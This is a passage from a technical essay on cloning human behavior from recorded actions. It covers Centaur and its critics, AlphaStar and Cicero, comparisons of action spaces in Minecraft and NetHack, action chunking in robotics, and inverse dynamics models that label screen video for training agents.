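If Centaur gives two options 50% each, the entropy H is 0.69. At 95% and 5% it is 0.20, and the person should answer faster. The team fitted this relationship to nearly four million response times. Centaur's entropies accounted for 58% of the variation, compared with 40% for Llama's and 38% for the psychologists' models. These percentages include the effect of other differences, such as some participants being slower overall, so entropy alone explains less. A clone trained only on choices can therefore estimate which decisions people find difficult, but it would not detect that a worker hesitated for four seconds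 over a refund that nearly everyone approves.

### Whether Centaur follows the task

Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well but question how it does so. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to regularities in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. A model could score well by learning these habits while hardly using the task. This resembles a clone of key presses that copies the previous action, although the habits Centaur learns really are part of human behavior.

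*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best, using three altered versions of the text. One left out the instructions, another left out everything except the choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the choices.

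The test with only the choices is the most damaging, because it leaves the model no options or winnings to reason about. The instruction to answer J is weaker evidence. Centaur is meant to predict people, and the people in the transcript had plainly not received that instruction, so ignoring it gave better predictions. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the context. The four tasks also may not be typical of the other 156 experiments.

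*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, from the University of Bristol, reports that Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike people's. Both this finding and the Hick's law result can be true, because Binz and colleagues calculated a time from how uncertain Centaur's predictions were. A model's predictions can be uncertain in the right places even if the reaction times it produces are not believable.

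The Nature paper by Binz and colleagues already answers part of this criticism. A model that had learned only the habits of its training experiments should have done poorly on logical reasoning, yet training on Psych-101 improved its predictions there. Centaur was also 64% accurate at predicting people's choices in economic games but only 35% accurate for an artificial player with matched statistics, which suggests it had learned something specific to people. The paper presents a predictive model as a first step toward a theory of the mind, a more modest claim than some of the criticism assumes. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions even the inference from matching behavior to matching the underlying processes. This is the important objection for a clone's designer, because a model that correctly predicts what people choose in familiar tasks can still be wrong about what would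 make them choose differently.

### Plans as an extra input

If a sequence of decisions reveals a plan, a designer can extract the plan and give it to the clone as an input. Two systems did this, and although both are now outdated, they show clearly what such an input can do.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, construct buildings and fight with armies. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). Its policy had an additional input z:

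π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, z)

For each recorded game, z contained the order in which the player made the first 20 buildings and units, along with statistics about what else the player made. Early in a game, the screen often looks the same whether a player is preparing an early attack or building up an economy, and z let the clone distinguish the two. During play, the agent was given z from a person's recorded game, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for following that z. The team found that human data was critical for good results. In its ablation, agents that used z ended up stronger than agents that only started from the clone and stayed close to it.

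The build order says what the player was going to do, but gives no reason for it. Like the next click in FDM-1, it comes from later in the same recording, and it helps by telling the clone at the start what the log would otherwise reveal only gradually. (Libraries of reusable skills, like the one in SkillAny, turn stretches of behavior into actions instead of inputs.)

Meta's Cicero, from *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022), needed plans for a different reason. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. A model that clones human messages can negotiate fluently even if its messages have no connection to the moves it plays. Cicero's language model therefore received an intent with each message, consisting of the moves the sender planned and the moves the sender wanted from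 the recipient.

The recordings contained no such intents, and the moves players finally made were poor substitutes, since a player may lie or change plans after writing. Meta's team therefore had a model infer the moves that fitted each message. In play, a planning program chose the moves and the language model wrote messages to match them. When the team removed the intents, expert raters found that fewer messages agreed with the plan and fewer were of high quality.

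The planning program mattered because a program that only clones human moves is easy to fool. In human games, a message like "I'm glad you agreed to leave Paris" usually follows a real agreement, so a clone that receives it tends to leave Paris even if it never agreed to. This is causal confusion again, with the message as the misleading cue instead of the brake light. Cicero finished in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league, but much of that success came from planning, which it had not simply copied from people.

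### Clicking to reveal information before choosing

A designer can sometimes recover a strategy from choices alone. The Centaur team reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of unequal reliability. From the choices, a language model generated the hypothesis that people count the favorable ratings and follow the best expert in a tie. Centaur predicted the choices better than this rule, so the team looked at the cases that only Centaur predicted correctly. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer favorable ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A rule that weighed both the number of favorable ratings and the experts' reliability then fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

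This works when the problems vary enough for the strategies to produce different choices. Process-tracing experiments don't need that variation because they make part of the deliberation visible. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) had people choose a route through a network of points with hidden values. People had to click on a point to see its value, so the clicks recorded what each person looked up, in what order, and when they stopped and set off.

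Here is a small example of my type of case that such clicks separate. Each route has two steps, and each step wins or loses points:

| Problem | Left route | Right route |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2, then +8 | −1, then +3 |
| Second | −6, then +8 | +4, then +3 |

Suppose one person looks only at the ends of the routes and another looks only at the first steps. In the first problem both go left, so a choice log records the same action for both. In the second, the person who looks at the ends goes left and wins 2 points, while the other goes right and wins 7. If half of the people plan in each way, a clone trained on choices from both problems can learn to predict 50% for each route in the second problem. But it can't predict from a particular person's choice in the first problem which way that person will go in the second, unless it also receives the clicks.

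Callaway and colleagues compared people's clicks with an ideal planner that weighs the benefit of further thinking against the effort, and with simple strategies such as best-first search, which always looks further along the most promising route so far. Best-first search is close to ideal in some networks and poor in others. People adapted their planning to the network, broadly as the ideal planner would, though they departed from the ideal in systematic ways. No single simple strategy described them all. A designer who sees a person use one strategy in one task therefore can't assume that the person will use it in the next.

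The clicks show which values a person saw but not how she combined them. The procedure may also change how people plan, because clicking is slower than glancing. A chess player, by contrast, can see the whole board without clicking.

### The same move from memory and from calculation

Suppose two players of equal rating reach the same position and both sacrifice a bishop. One remembers the move from a book and plays it in two seconds. The other has never seen it and calculates for three minutes. Their move records are identical. As long as the opponent follows the book, both players may continue to make the same moves, and a clone can imitate them without knowing how each one found the sacrifice.

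Then the opponent answers the sacrifice with a move that isn't in the book, and the usual follow-up now loses a piece. The first player, who remembered the sacrifice, may play the follow-up out of habit, while the second may have considered this reply during her three minutes of calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the players who make the sacrifice remember it and the rest calculate it, and that 70% of those who remember it play the losing follow-up, compared with 10% of those who calculate. A clone trained only on moves should predict the mistake with a probability of 46% for both players.

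Thinking time would help the clone tell these players apart. Suppose 90% of the players who remember the sacrifice play it within five seconds, but only 10% of those who calculate it do. After a quick sacrifice, the probability that the player was relying on memory rises from 60% to 93%, and the clone should predict the mistake with a probability of 66%. After a slow one, these probabilities are 14% and 19%. Dziwniel and Lu's model could learn this kind of difference because it receives recent thinking times, whereas Maia-3 could not. Dziwniel and Lu's experiments don't show whether their model did learn it, because they changed the thinking times and the clock together.

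Time spent on one move can also affect later moves. The player who calculated has three minutes less for the rest of the game. Dziwniel and Lu point to research suggesting that hurried players rely more on recognition and less on calculation, so she may later make mistakes that the other player has time to avoid. A clone that takes the clock as input could predict those mistakes without any record of how either player found the sacrifice.

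Published accuracy figures are of little use for studying such cases. McIlroy-Young and colleagues excluded the first ten half-moves of each game from their tests because players have often memorized them, and excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock because they may be almost random. Later tests of Maia-3 and Allie apply similar filters. To find out whether a clone distinguishes memory from calculation, a researcher would have to keep the opening moves, select games in which the opponent departs from known opening theory, and compare the clone's predictions after quick and slow replies with what the players did.

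## The same tasks under different action spaces

We learn little about action spaces by comparing the scores of a chess clone and a Minecraft clone, because the two differ in so many other ways. A fairer test keeps the task fixed and changes only the format of the model's actions. The broadest test of this kind is OpenHA, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2025.

### Minecraft with keys, phrases, targets and codes

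Every agent in the comparison started from the same vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The training data came from OpenAI's VPT recordings of human play, which contain only the screen and the player's inputs. A rule-based program translated the inputs into phrases and commands, and a neural network learned its own codes for the same inputs.

| Action space | Example of one action |
|---|---|
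| Raw keys | a reserved symbol for each key or size of mouse movement |
| Keys as text | move(dx='4.0', dy='-1.0') and keyDown(keys=(keyboard.w)) |
| Motion phrases | "Go forward, turn left" |
| Object and location | Mine(object='oak_log', position=[100, 200]) |
| Skills | "chop down trees" |
| Learned codes | one of 15,000 codes, each standing for a stretch of input |

The last four are abstracted actions, which a second, much smaller network carries out. Wang and colleagues tested the agents on more than 800 tasks, at least three times each, in worlds that the training data did not include. They report no results for raw keys. The success rates for the others were:

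| Action space | Exploring and handling objects | Crafting and menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys as text | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Motion phrases | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Object and location | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Skills | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Learned codes | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |

The agents with abstracted actions were trained on the same number of action tokens, but the text agent's training used more than twice as many tokens in total (3.6 billion compared with 1.6 billion). Its lead in crafting may therefore be partly due to more training.

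Most of the pattern follows from what each action space can express. Crafting requires dragging particular items into particular slots, and "turn left" can't identify a slot. An action that names an object and its position works well for hitting a zombie in plain view, but it can't name a tree behind the player. The agent then falls back on a general "explore" action, whereas a motion phrase could tell it to turn around. Keys can express everything a player can do, including every step of crafting, but the model has to work out the aiming and steering by itself.

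The averages also hide large differences within each family. The agent with motion phrases was the best at killing a sheep, succeeding in nearly 100% of attempts. The agent with skills had the lowest average for exploring and handling objects but was the best at chopping down trees, with a 95% success rate.

One weakness of the comparison is that each abstracted action space had its own translating network, built and trained differently. A skill such as "chop down trees" works only if the translator has learned what those words mean, and it must learn this for every object in the game. The low average for skills may therefore be due more to a translator that can translate few requests than to a flaw in using skills to describe what players do.

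### An abstracted action as a thought

Wang and colleagues then removed the translator. In their Chain of Action, a single model first writes an abstracted action and then the key presses, so that the abstracted action serves as a thought. If A is the abstracted action and a the key press, the model learns

P(A, a | instruction, screen) = P(A | instruction, screen) × P(a | instruction, screen, A)

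Suppose there is a tree on the left of the screen and a sheep on the right, and half of the players go to each. A key-level clone has to learn directly that players turn left half of the time. With Chain of Action, the model first predicts the target's position, giving the tree and the sheep a probability of 0.5 each. The probability of turning left is then, say, 0.98 if it has written the tree's position and 0.02 if it has written the sheep's. The overall probability of turning left is still 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5. Chain of Action doesn't make it easier to predict which target a player will choose, but it splits a hard prediction into a choice of target and an easy geometric prediction of which way to turn.

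A model that writes a thought before every key press can still switch from "tree" to "sheep" a moment later. The agents with translators are steadier because one abstracted action covers many inputs. They are also faster. With object-and-location actions, the agent with a translator ran at 5.6 frames a second and the model with Chain of Action at 1.2, both far below the 20 frames a second of the original recordings.

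It is hard to tell how much the thoughts improved play. Wang and colleagues credit them with raising the motion agent's success rate in combat from 4.3% to 25.6%, but the figures in this comparison are almost identical to those they give elsewhere for a model trained on several action spaces at once. Models trained with only one kind of thought did less well in combat, succeeding 15.8% of the time with motion phrases and 14.8% with objects and locations. The latter is well below the 26.5% that the agent with a translator achieved.

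Mixing action spaces has better support. Wang and colleagues trained one model on keys, motion phrases and object-and-location actions together, then told it which format to use in each test:

| Format during the test | Training data | Exploring and handling objects | Crafting and menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | Keys only | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Keys only | Mixed | 27.5% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
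| Motion phrase, then keys | Motion and keys | 31.2% | not reported | 15.8% |
| Motion phrase, then keys | Mixed | 24.8% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Object and location, then keys | Objects and keys | 24.9% | not reported | 14.8% |
| Object and location, then keys | Mixed | 30.1% | 35.1% | 29.8% |

Each of these models trained on about 3.6 billion tokens. The mixed model did better in six of the seven comparisons, although the first gain was negligible. Even when it wrote only key presses, its success in combat tripled. On ten combat tasks that the team tested more heavily, the gain was smaller, from 27.1% to 40.0%. The phrases and targets were all translated from recorded play, so they added no information about the players, but they seem to have helped during training in the same way as the explanations that Claude wrote for OpenCUA.

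### Skills and single commands in NetHack

NetHack is a text-based game in which the player descends through more than 50 levels of a dungeon, and a single mistake can end the game. In September 2026, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, compared language models that played it with single commands, such as a step east, with 78 skills, or with both. Each skill is a short program, such as "explore" or "open doors", that issues commands until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as an injury. The table gives the average dungeon level that the models reached:

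| Model and training | Single commands | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models without further training | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Llama 3.1, reinforcement learning | 1.46 | 4.80 | 4.85 |
| Qwen 3.5, reinforcement learning | 1.54 | 4.97 | 5.51 |
| Llama 3.1, imitation | not tested | not tested | 4.58 |
| Qwen 3.5, imitation | not tested | not tested | 4.70 |

Only the last two rows concern imitation. For these, Llama and Qwen learned from 1,024 games played by a larger model, Gemma 4, which had reached level 4.06 on average with the same skills. The copies played about as well as Gemma 4, and reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from them than from the original models. The study is good evidence that the action space affects how well a model plays and how fast it learns from rewards. But no person played any of the games, and the team tried imitation only with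 skills, so the study doesn't compare action spaces for cloning.

The skills also contain knowledge that the single commands lack, because the researchers wrote them from what people know about NetHack. A model that chooses "explore" doesn't need to know how to find its way through a dungeon. A clone built on such skills would learn when a player explores but would take its route from the program. Two players who search a level in different ways could have identical records.

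Giving a model both skills and single commands costs more (an average of $1.36 per game, against $0.59 with skills alone) but lets it handle cases that the programmers didn't foresee. In one game, a guard in a vault told GPT-5 to drop its gold, and no skill could do that. After several failed attempts with skills, the model used single commands to drop 650 pieces and walk out, then went back to the "explore" skill. When Cupiał and colleagues removed whole groups of skills, performance generally dropped less for models that could fall back on single commands.

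### More data for a finer action space

The best action space may depend on how much training data there is. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* reports that with less than 10 billion tokens of training data, native mouse and keyboard inputs did no better in Minecraft than interface-level actions that point to a place on the screen. A vision-language model can already point at objects in a picture, but it has to learn from scratch how far the view turns when the mouse moves four units. With more game data, native inputs nearly caught up.

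The agent using native inputs then improved with data that the other format could not easily use. Another 200 billion tokens from other games raised its success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and pictures, text and recordings of other software agents raised it to 72%. Key presses can be recorded the same way in every game, whereas commands such as "mine" or "approach" need new rules for each one. But the team didn't give the interface-level agent the same additional data, so the experiment shows how much data native inputs make available, but not which format would teach a model more from the same recordings. Native inputs would probably have no advantage for someone with a small collection of recordings from one program.

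Even the meaning of a key press depends on the game, so the team varied it in some of the training data. Software replaced the W key with another key, such as X, and the instructions stated that X now meant "move forward". Without this change, the model tended to press familiar keys regardless of the instructions. The recorded behavior stayed the same, but the model could no longer predict it from the keys other players usually pressed.

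### How small errors add up

An encoding can make a task harder or easier without losing any information. For example, if we divide a recording made at 20 ticks a second into blocks of ten ticks and treat each block as one action, the clone makes a tenth as many choices. We can still recover the original recording by unpacking the blocks.

The usual argument for making fewer choices is that errors compound. In Minecraft, a proficient player needs about 970 ticks to get a crafting table and about 24,000 to get diamond tools. Suppose that a clone does the right thing at 99.9% of ticks, and that a single wrong tick ruins the attempt. Its chances of success are:

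crafting table: 0.999^970 ≈ 0.38

diamond tools: 0.999^24,000 ≈ 0.00000000004

To get diamond tools in half of its attempts, it could afford only one mistake in about 35,000 ticks.

Grouping ticks into blocks doesn't by itself improve these odds. If a block is right only when all ten of its ticks are right, it is right 99.0% of the time (0.999^10), and 97 blocks in a row still succeed 38% of the time. Coarser actions help if the clone gets a whole block right more often than it would get ten separate ticks all right. At 99.9% per block, for example, it would get the crafting table 91% of the time. An abstracted action such as "approach the sheep" can be more reliable than ten separate ticks because the translator keeps correcting its steering.

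The example is too pessimistic because players recover from most mistakes. Someone who turns slightly too far just turns back. If only one mistake in a hundred is fatal, the same clone gets the crafting table 99% of the time and diamond tools 79% of the time, ignoring the time it spends recovering. The proportion of fatal mistakes depends on the task. One press of Backspace fixes a wrong letter in a text box, but a wrong click on Send may be impossible to undo.

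A clone may also be worse at recovering than the person it copies, since a mistake can take it outside the situations in the recordings. If the clone errs with probability ε at each of H steps, and after its first error loses everything it could still have gained, the expected loss is about

ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

Doubling the number of steps, H, then makes the loss four times as large. If a single mistake adds at most a fixed amount μ to the loss, because the expert could take over and correct it, the loss can grow in proportion to H. Methods that achieve this let the clone act, then ask the expert what to do in the situations the clone has reached.

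### When longer tasks are no harder to copy

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that ordinary cloning can do much better than the older theory suggests. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, their bound is

J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J is the average total reward, R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn, n is the number of recordings, and |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and the number of steps doesn't appear in it.

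The reason is that a longer recording also contains more examples. With the same number of recordings, a clone of the 24,000-step task has about 25 times as many examples as a clone of the 970-step task, so there is no reason to expect both to be right at 99.9% of steps. The proof bounds the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during an attempt. This result requires the logarithmic penalty that nearly all of the clones so far minimize.

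The bound has three main conditions. The same network has to act at every step, so that |Π| doesn't grow with the length of the task. The total reward has to stay within a fixed range, as it does when only success counts. Finally, the network has to be able to represent the expert's policy. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the shortfall generally shrinks more slowly, and halving it may take four times as many recordings. Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall didn't depend on length in a simulated walking task, as predicted, and that it shrank slightly with length in an Atari game, but their experts were trained programs rather than people.

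People are likely to violate the third condition, because a phone call or the time they have already spent thinking can affect what they do next. No policy that uses only the current screen can match their behavior, however many recordings it is trained on.

### Predicting several steps at once

Action chunking is a common remedy in robotics. From one observation o_t, the clone predicts the next k actions together and carries out some or all of them before it looks again:

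minimize over θ:  Σ −log π_θ(a_t, …, a_(t+k−1) | o_t)

NitroGen's 16 ticks at a time are an example from games. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, investigated why this works, using human demonstrations of tasks for robot arms. They compared chunks with two ways of choosing one action at a time from older observations. A delayed clone always acts on what it saw a fixed number of steps ago, and a randomly delayed clone picks a new delay at every step. The success rates on some of their simulated tasks were:

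| Tasks | One step, current observation | Chunks | One step, fixed delay | One step, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |

On Libero-90, the observation from half a second earlier predicted the person's next action better than any other single observation, including the current one. In one task, the person moves the arm down to a drawer, pauses at the handle, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulls. Nothing on the screen changes during the pause, so a clone given only the current observation can't distinguish the start of the pause from the end. A delayed clone, which receives the earlier observation instead, still sees the arm coming down and can time the pull from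 that.

The same applies to the refund worker's four-second pause. Suppose he always pauses for exactly 80 ticks. A clone that chooses an action at every tick from an unchanging screen can at best start moving with a probability of 1/80 at each tick. Its pauses have the right average length, but 22% of them last a second or less, and 13% last more than eight seconds. A clone that predicts 100 ticks at once could reproduce the pause exactly, but it would still not capture what he was thinking about, and it would miss anything that appeared on the screen during the pause.

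Acting on older observations also limits compounding errors, because the clone had less time to drift away from the recorded situations before making those observations. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, for a robot whose movements respond smoothly to its inputs, small errors can grow by a factor of up to about 2^H over H steps if the clone acts on the current observation. With chunks of k steps, the factor is at most about (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, the factor is roughly a million without chunks and 121 with chunks of ten. A delayed clone has the same bound as chunking even though it makes a new choice at every step, so making fewer choices doesn't explain the benefit of chunking in this setting.

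Chunks still beat a fixed delay on some tasks, such as Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to the variety of predictions that a chunking model learns to make. It learns to predict the same action from the current observation, the previous one, the one before that, and so on, and combining different predictors usually reduces errors. The random delay uses all of these predictions and nearly matches chunking. On three tasks with a real robot arm, it did at least as well as chunking.

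These results come from robots that act 15 to 20 times a second. At 50 to 60 times a second, delayed clones no longer matched chunking, but they improved greatly when the researchers treated five steps as one action. The researchers suggest that people update movements they guide by sight only about 2 to 10 times a second, so a faster recording mostly captures people carrying out choices they have already made. If this is right, a computer-use clone running at 30 frames a second also makes several choices for each one the person made.

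### When unlimited data does not help

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) tested whether more data would solve the remaining problems of one-step clones. They wrote programs that move a simulated robot arm in a human-like way, with smooth paths, varied strategies and occasional mistakes. The programs can produce up to 200,000 steps a second, so a clone never has to see the same example twice.

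On two tasks, clones that chose one step at a time failed almost completely, while clones that chose 25 steps (half a second of movement) at once did well. The two main explanations are that errors compound and that the demonstrator follows a plan that the current state doesn't reveal. Park and Levine tested the second by having the demonstrator make a new plan at every step. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, so both explanations may be partly right. The result is compatible with the theorem by Foster and colleagues, because a demonstrator with a hidden plan violates the theorem's third condition, even with unlimited recordings.

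A memory of the last 24 states, which should reveal much of the demonstrator's plan, made the one-step clone better at predicting the demonstrator's actions but worse at the task. One possible reason is causal confusion, since the history lets the clone continue whatever it was already doing. Another is that a longer history can differ from the training data in more ways. Park and Levine leave the question open.

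They also show how much the form of the data matters when the content is identical. Multiplying the input spatial coordinates by 10 or by 0.1 changes no information and barely affected the training loss, yet it substantially changed how often the clones succeeded. The form of the output also mattered. Small networks did better when they chose from learned codes for stretches of movement than when they refined random numbers into movements.

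### Success is not resemblance

Almost all of these comparisons measure how often the agent completes tasks, which is reasonable for building a capable agent but a poor test of whether a clone resembles the person it copies. If a player loses a third of her fights, a perfect clone of her would too, so an action space that raises the clone's success rate to 90% makes it less like her. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the recorded players would have succeeded at the OpenHA tasks, so readers can't tell whether the mixed model's better fighting made it more like those players.

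Accuracy in predicting recorded actions is closer to what a clone's designer wants to know, but it can rank models differently than task success does, as with the clones that remembered 24 states. Lazzati and colleagues found something similar in Libero-90, where the tasks in which older observations most improved prediction of the person's actions were not reliably the ones in which chunking most improved success. Prediction accuracy also tests the clone only in situations that the person reached.

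Park and Levine's best measure combined the two. They let the clone act and, at each state it reached, computed what the demonstrating program would have done there. The difference between the clone's action and the program's tracked success better than errors on recorded data did. The refund shop could do the same with its worker by showing him half-finished requests as the clone left them and recording how he continues. To compare clones with different action spaces, the shop would first have to convert their actions to a common form. It could check both a key-level clone and one that only outputs "approve" against the worker's decisions, but only the key-level clone can be wrong about how long he hesitates.

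## Recovering actions from video with inverse dynamics models

Most of the clones compared so far learned from logs of what people pressed. The web holds far more video of people using computers than anyone has logged, but the video shows the screen without the inputs. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers each action from the frames before and after it, so engineers can use one to label video and then train a clone on the labeled video.

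### From logged hours to unlogged ones

The method has four steps:

1. Record some people's screens together with their key presses and mouse movements.
2. Train an IDM on these recordings to infer each action from the surrounding frames.
3. Run the IDM on video that has no log. Its guesses serve as pseudo-labels, meaning labels that come from a model instead of an input log.
4. Clone the pseudo-labels as if they were the log.

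The second and fourth steps have nearly the same objective:

labeler: minimize Σ −log h(a_t | o_1, …, o_T)

clone: minimize Σ −log π(â_t | o_1, …, o_t)

Here h is the labeler, a_t is a logged action, and â_t is a pseudo-label. The labeler's input includes observations up to the end of the clip, o_T, while the clone's input includes only those up to the current timestep, o_t.

*Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2018) used an early version of the method, without recorded human actions. An agent first tried out actions to learn what they did, then inferred a demonstrator's actions and cloned them. Baker and colleagues noted that an agent that explores badly may never reach the situations in the demonstrations, so its labeler never learns to label them. For VPT, they therefore paid people to play Minecraft and trained the labeler on 1,962 hours of their play.

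On recordings it had not seen, the labeler got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement (R² = 0.97). A web search had found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. A filter removed footage with webcam pictures, logos or the wrong game mode, and the labeler supplied actions for the remaining 70,000 hours. As few as 100 logged hours were enough to train a fairly accurate labeler.

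### Why labeling takes less data than cloning

In the earlier example of the tree and the sheep, half of the players turn each way, so a clone can't predict a player's turn with better than 50% accuracy. The labeler also receives the next few frames, so it can identify the turn without information about the player's goal. If the scenery slides to the right, she turned left. Baker and colleagues attribute the labeler's advantage to the fact that a game's mechanics are far simpler than the range of things people do in it. In their tests, the labeler was about a hundred times as data-efficient as a clone trained on the same recordings.

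*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this. The rule a labeler has to learn is usually simpler than a person's policy, and less random. Randomness matters because estimating a frequency takes many examples. With 100 recorded players between the tree and the sheep, the estimate of the share who turn left has a typical error of 5 percentage points. The connection between sliding scenery and turning is the same every time, so a few examples may be enough to learn it.

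Morin and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the labeler's errors can spoil the clone:

average D(π* ‖ π̂) ≤ average D(h* ‖ ĥ)

D measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. By this measure, the clone trained on the pseudo-labels (π̂) is no further from the person's policy (π*) than the trained labeler (ĥ) is from an ideal labeler (h*) that assigns each action its true probability given the frames. The result assumes unlimited unlogged video, a flexible enough clone, and the same behavior in the video as in the log.

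A labeler can be trained without examples of people. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained its labeler on about 600,000 web interactions performed by scripts. The scripts picked actions at random, clicked around visible buttons and typed common English words, according to the appendix to the 2026 conference version. Although the scripts had no purpose, the labeler turned tutorials by real people into training data that improved several agents.

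The advantage shrinks when actions leave few visible traces. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Keys*, trained labelers for five keys in the racing game Trackmania, using 25 minutes of logged play. They scored each key separately:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the presses that the labeler found, FP those it reported wrongly, and FN those it missed. The best labeler scored 0.92 for accelerating and 0.87 for steering in either direction. A behavioral clone for the same game, which has to predict the keys before their effects appear, typically scores about 0.9 for accelerating and 0.8 for steering.

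Pillai and colleagues suspect, but haven't confirmed, that their labeler learned partly what players usually do, not only how to read their actions from the screen. If most drivers brake early in a certain corner and one brakes late, such a labeler might mark her as braking early too. A clone trained on those pseudo-labels would miss what is distinctive about her driving, no matter how many hours of video it had.

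### Eleven million hours of screen video

Standard Intelligence used this method to train FDM-1 on ordinary desktop work. Contractors supplied 40,000 hours of logged screen recordings, about twenty times as many as VPT had. The company then used its labeler on 11 million hours of video, but trained FDM-1 on only a portion of it.

The labeler uses masked diffusion. It receives all the frames of a clip, with a blank in place of each action, and gives probabilities for every blank. It fills in the blanks where its top prediction has the highest probability, then predicts the rest again using those actions. It repeats this over 16 steps, so the easy actions can help it infer the hard ones.

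Standard Intelligence first tried a labeler that also used later frames but was trained with an ordinary loss, and typos were extremely common in its output. The reason is probably similar to the trouble with VPT's independent buttons. Suppose a "k" appears on the screen, and the key press is equally likely to belong to either of two time steps. A labeler that samples each step independently produces exactly one "k" half of the time, two a quarter of the time, and none a quarter of the time. With masked diffusion, the model can fill in one step first and take the result into account when it fills in the other.

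FDM-1 learns to predict the next action from the earlier frames and actions. It did not start from a language model, and it writes no reasoning before it acts. Its encoder fits about 1 hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, so the clone can use events from much earlier in a task. (VPT's clone had a memory of six seconds.)

To evaluate the pseudo-labels, the company trained models on either the contractors' logs or the pseudo-labeled video and tested both on six tasks, with 5,000 attempts per task at each checkpoint. Models trained on pseudo-labels did better than those trained on contractor data at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols and operating interfaces. They improved more slowly at typing and verbal memory, which the company attributes to labeling errors.

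The guessed actions were better training data than the real ones, but the collection labeled with them was also much larger, and the contractor runs ended early because the model had begun to repeat its data. The web videos probably also covered more kinds of software. The comparison therefore shows that plentiful approximate labels can be more useful than scarce exact ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of label quality. Label errors probably matter more for typing than for pointer movements, since a pointer a few pixels off may still hit the button, while one wrong letter can spoil a password.

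The company also trained FDM-1 on less than an hour of driving data, and the model could then steer a car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys. At the start of this training, it already predicted the driver's choice between left, right and no key with 50% accuracy. A model that had only the video encoder did significantly worse, which suggests that FDM-1 had learned something about steering from screen recordings.

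### Five other labelers

Later labelers differ mainly in which actions they can identify. VideoAgentTrek, by Lu and colleagues, uses one model to find actions in tutorials and a second to determine what the person clicked or typed. Watch and Learn infers a single action from each pair of screenshots.

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses a labeler that gives each input event a time instead of choosing an action at every tick. The refund worker's four-second pause is then recorded as the gap between two event times, with no null actions to outweigh the decision in training.

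p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* takes ten screenshots, a fifth of a second apart, and lists the inputs they imply. *Pixels to Keys* is deliberately narrow, with five keys and no mouse.

| Labeler | Actions it can name | Accuracy | Effect of training on its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek | Click, drag, key press, scroll, type | F1 of 0.78 for finding actions | OSWorld-Verified: 9.3% to 15.8% |
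| Watch and Learn | Click, release, scroll, type, wait, move | 91.7%, including position and text | OSWorld-Verified: 1.9% to 13.0% for one model, 27.3% to 31.1% for another |
| D2E | Keyboard and mouse events with times | Keyboard: 61% to 86% in familiar games, 28% and 48% in two new ones | Robot navigation: 75.3% to 83.3%; robot arm: 96.6% down to 92.2% |
| p(doom) | Keys with modifiers, clicks, movement, scrolling | F1 of 0.86; mouse R² of 0.66 | No results reported |
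| Pixels to Keys | Five keys | Average F1 of 0.79 in Trackmania, 0.62 in Cyberpunk 2077 | No results reported |

The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the labelers because the tests differ too much. VideoAgentTrek counts a predicted action as correct if its type is right and the predicted and true times overlap at all. Watch and Learn's test set came from the same scripts as its training data, so the labeler may do worse on videos of people. p(doom) tested on 44 hand-checked clips from Macs. D2E's text reports 63% keyboard accuracy on Battlefield 6, a shooter not in its labeler's original training data, but its table reports 48% without further training and 59% with it.

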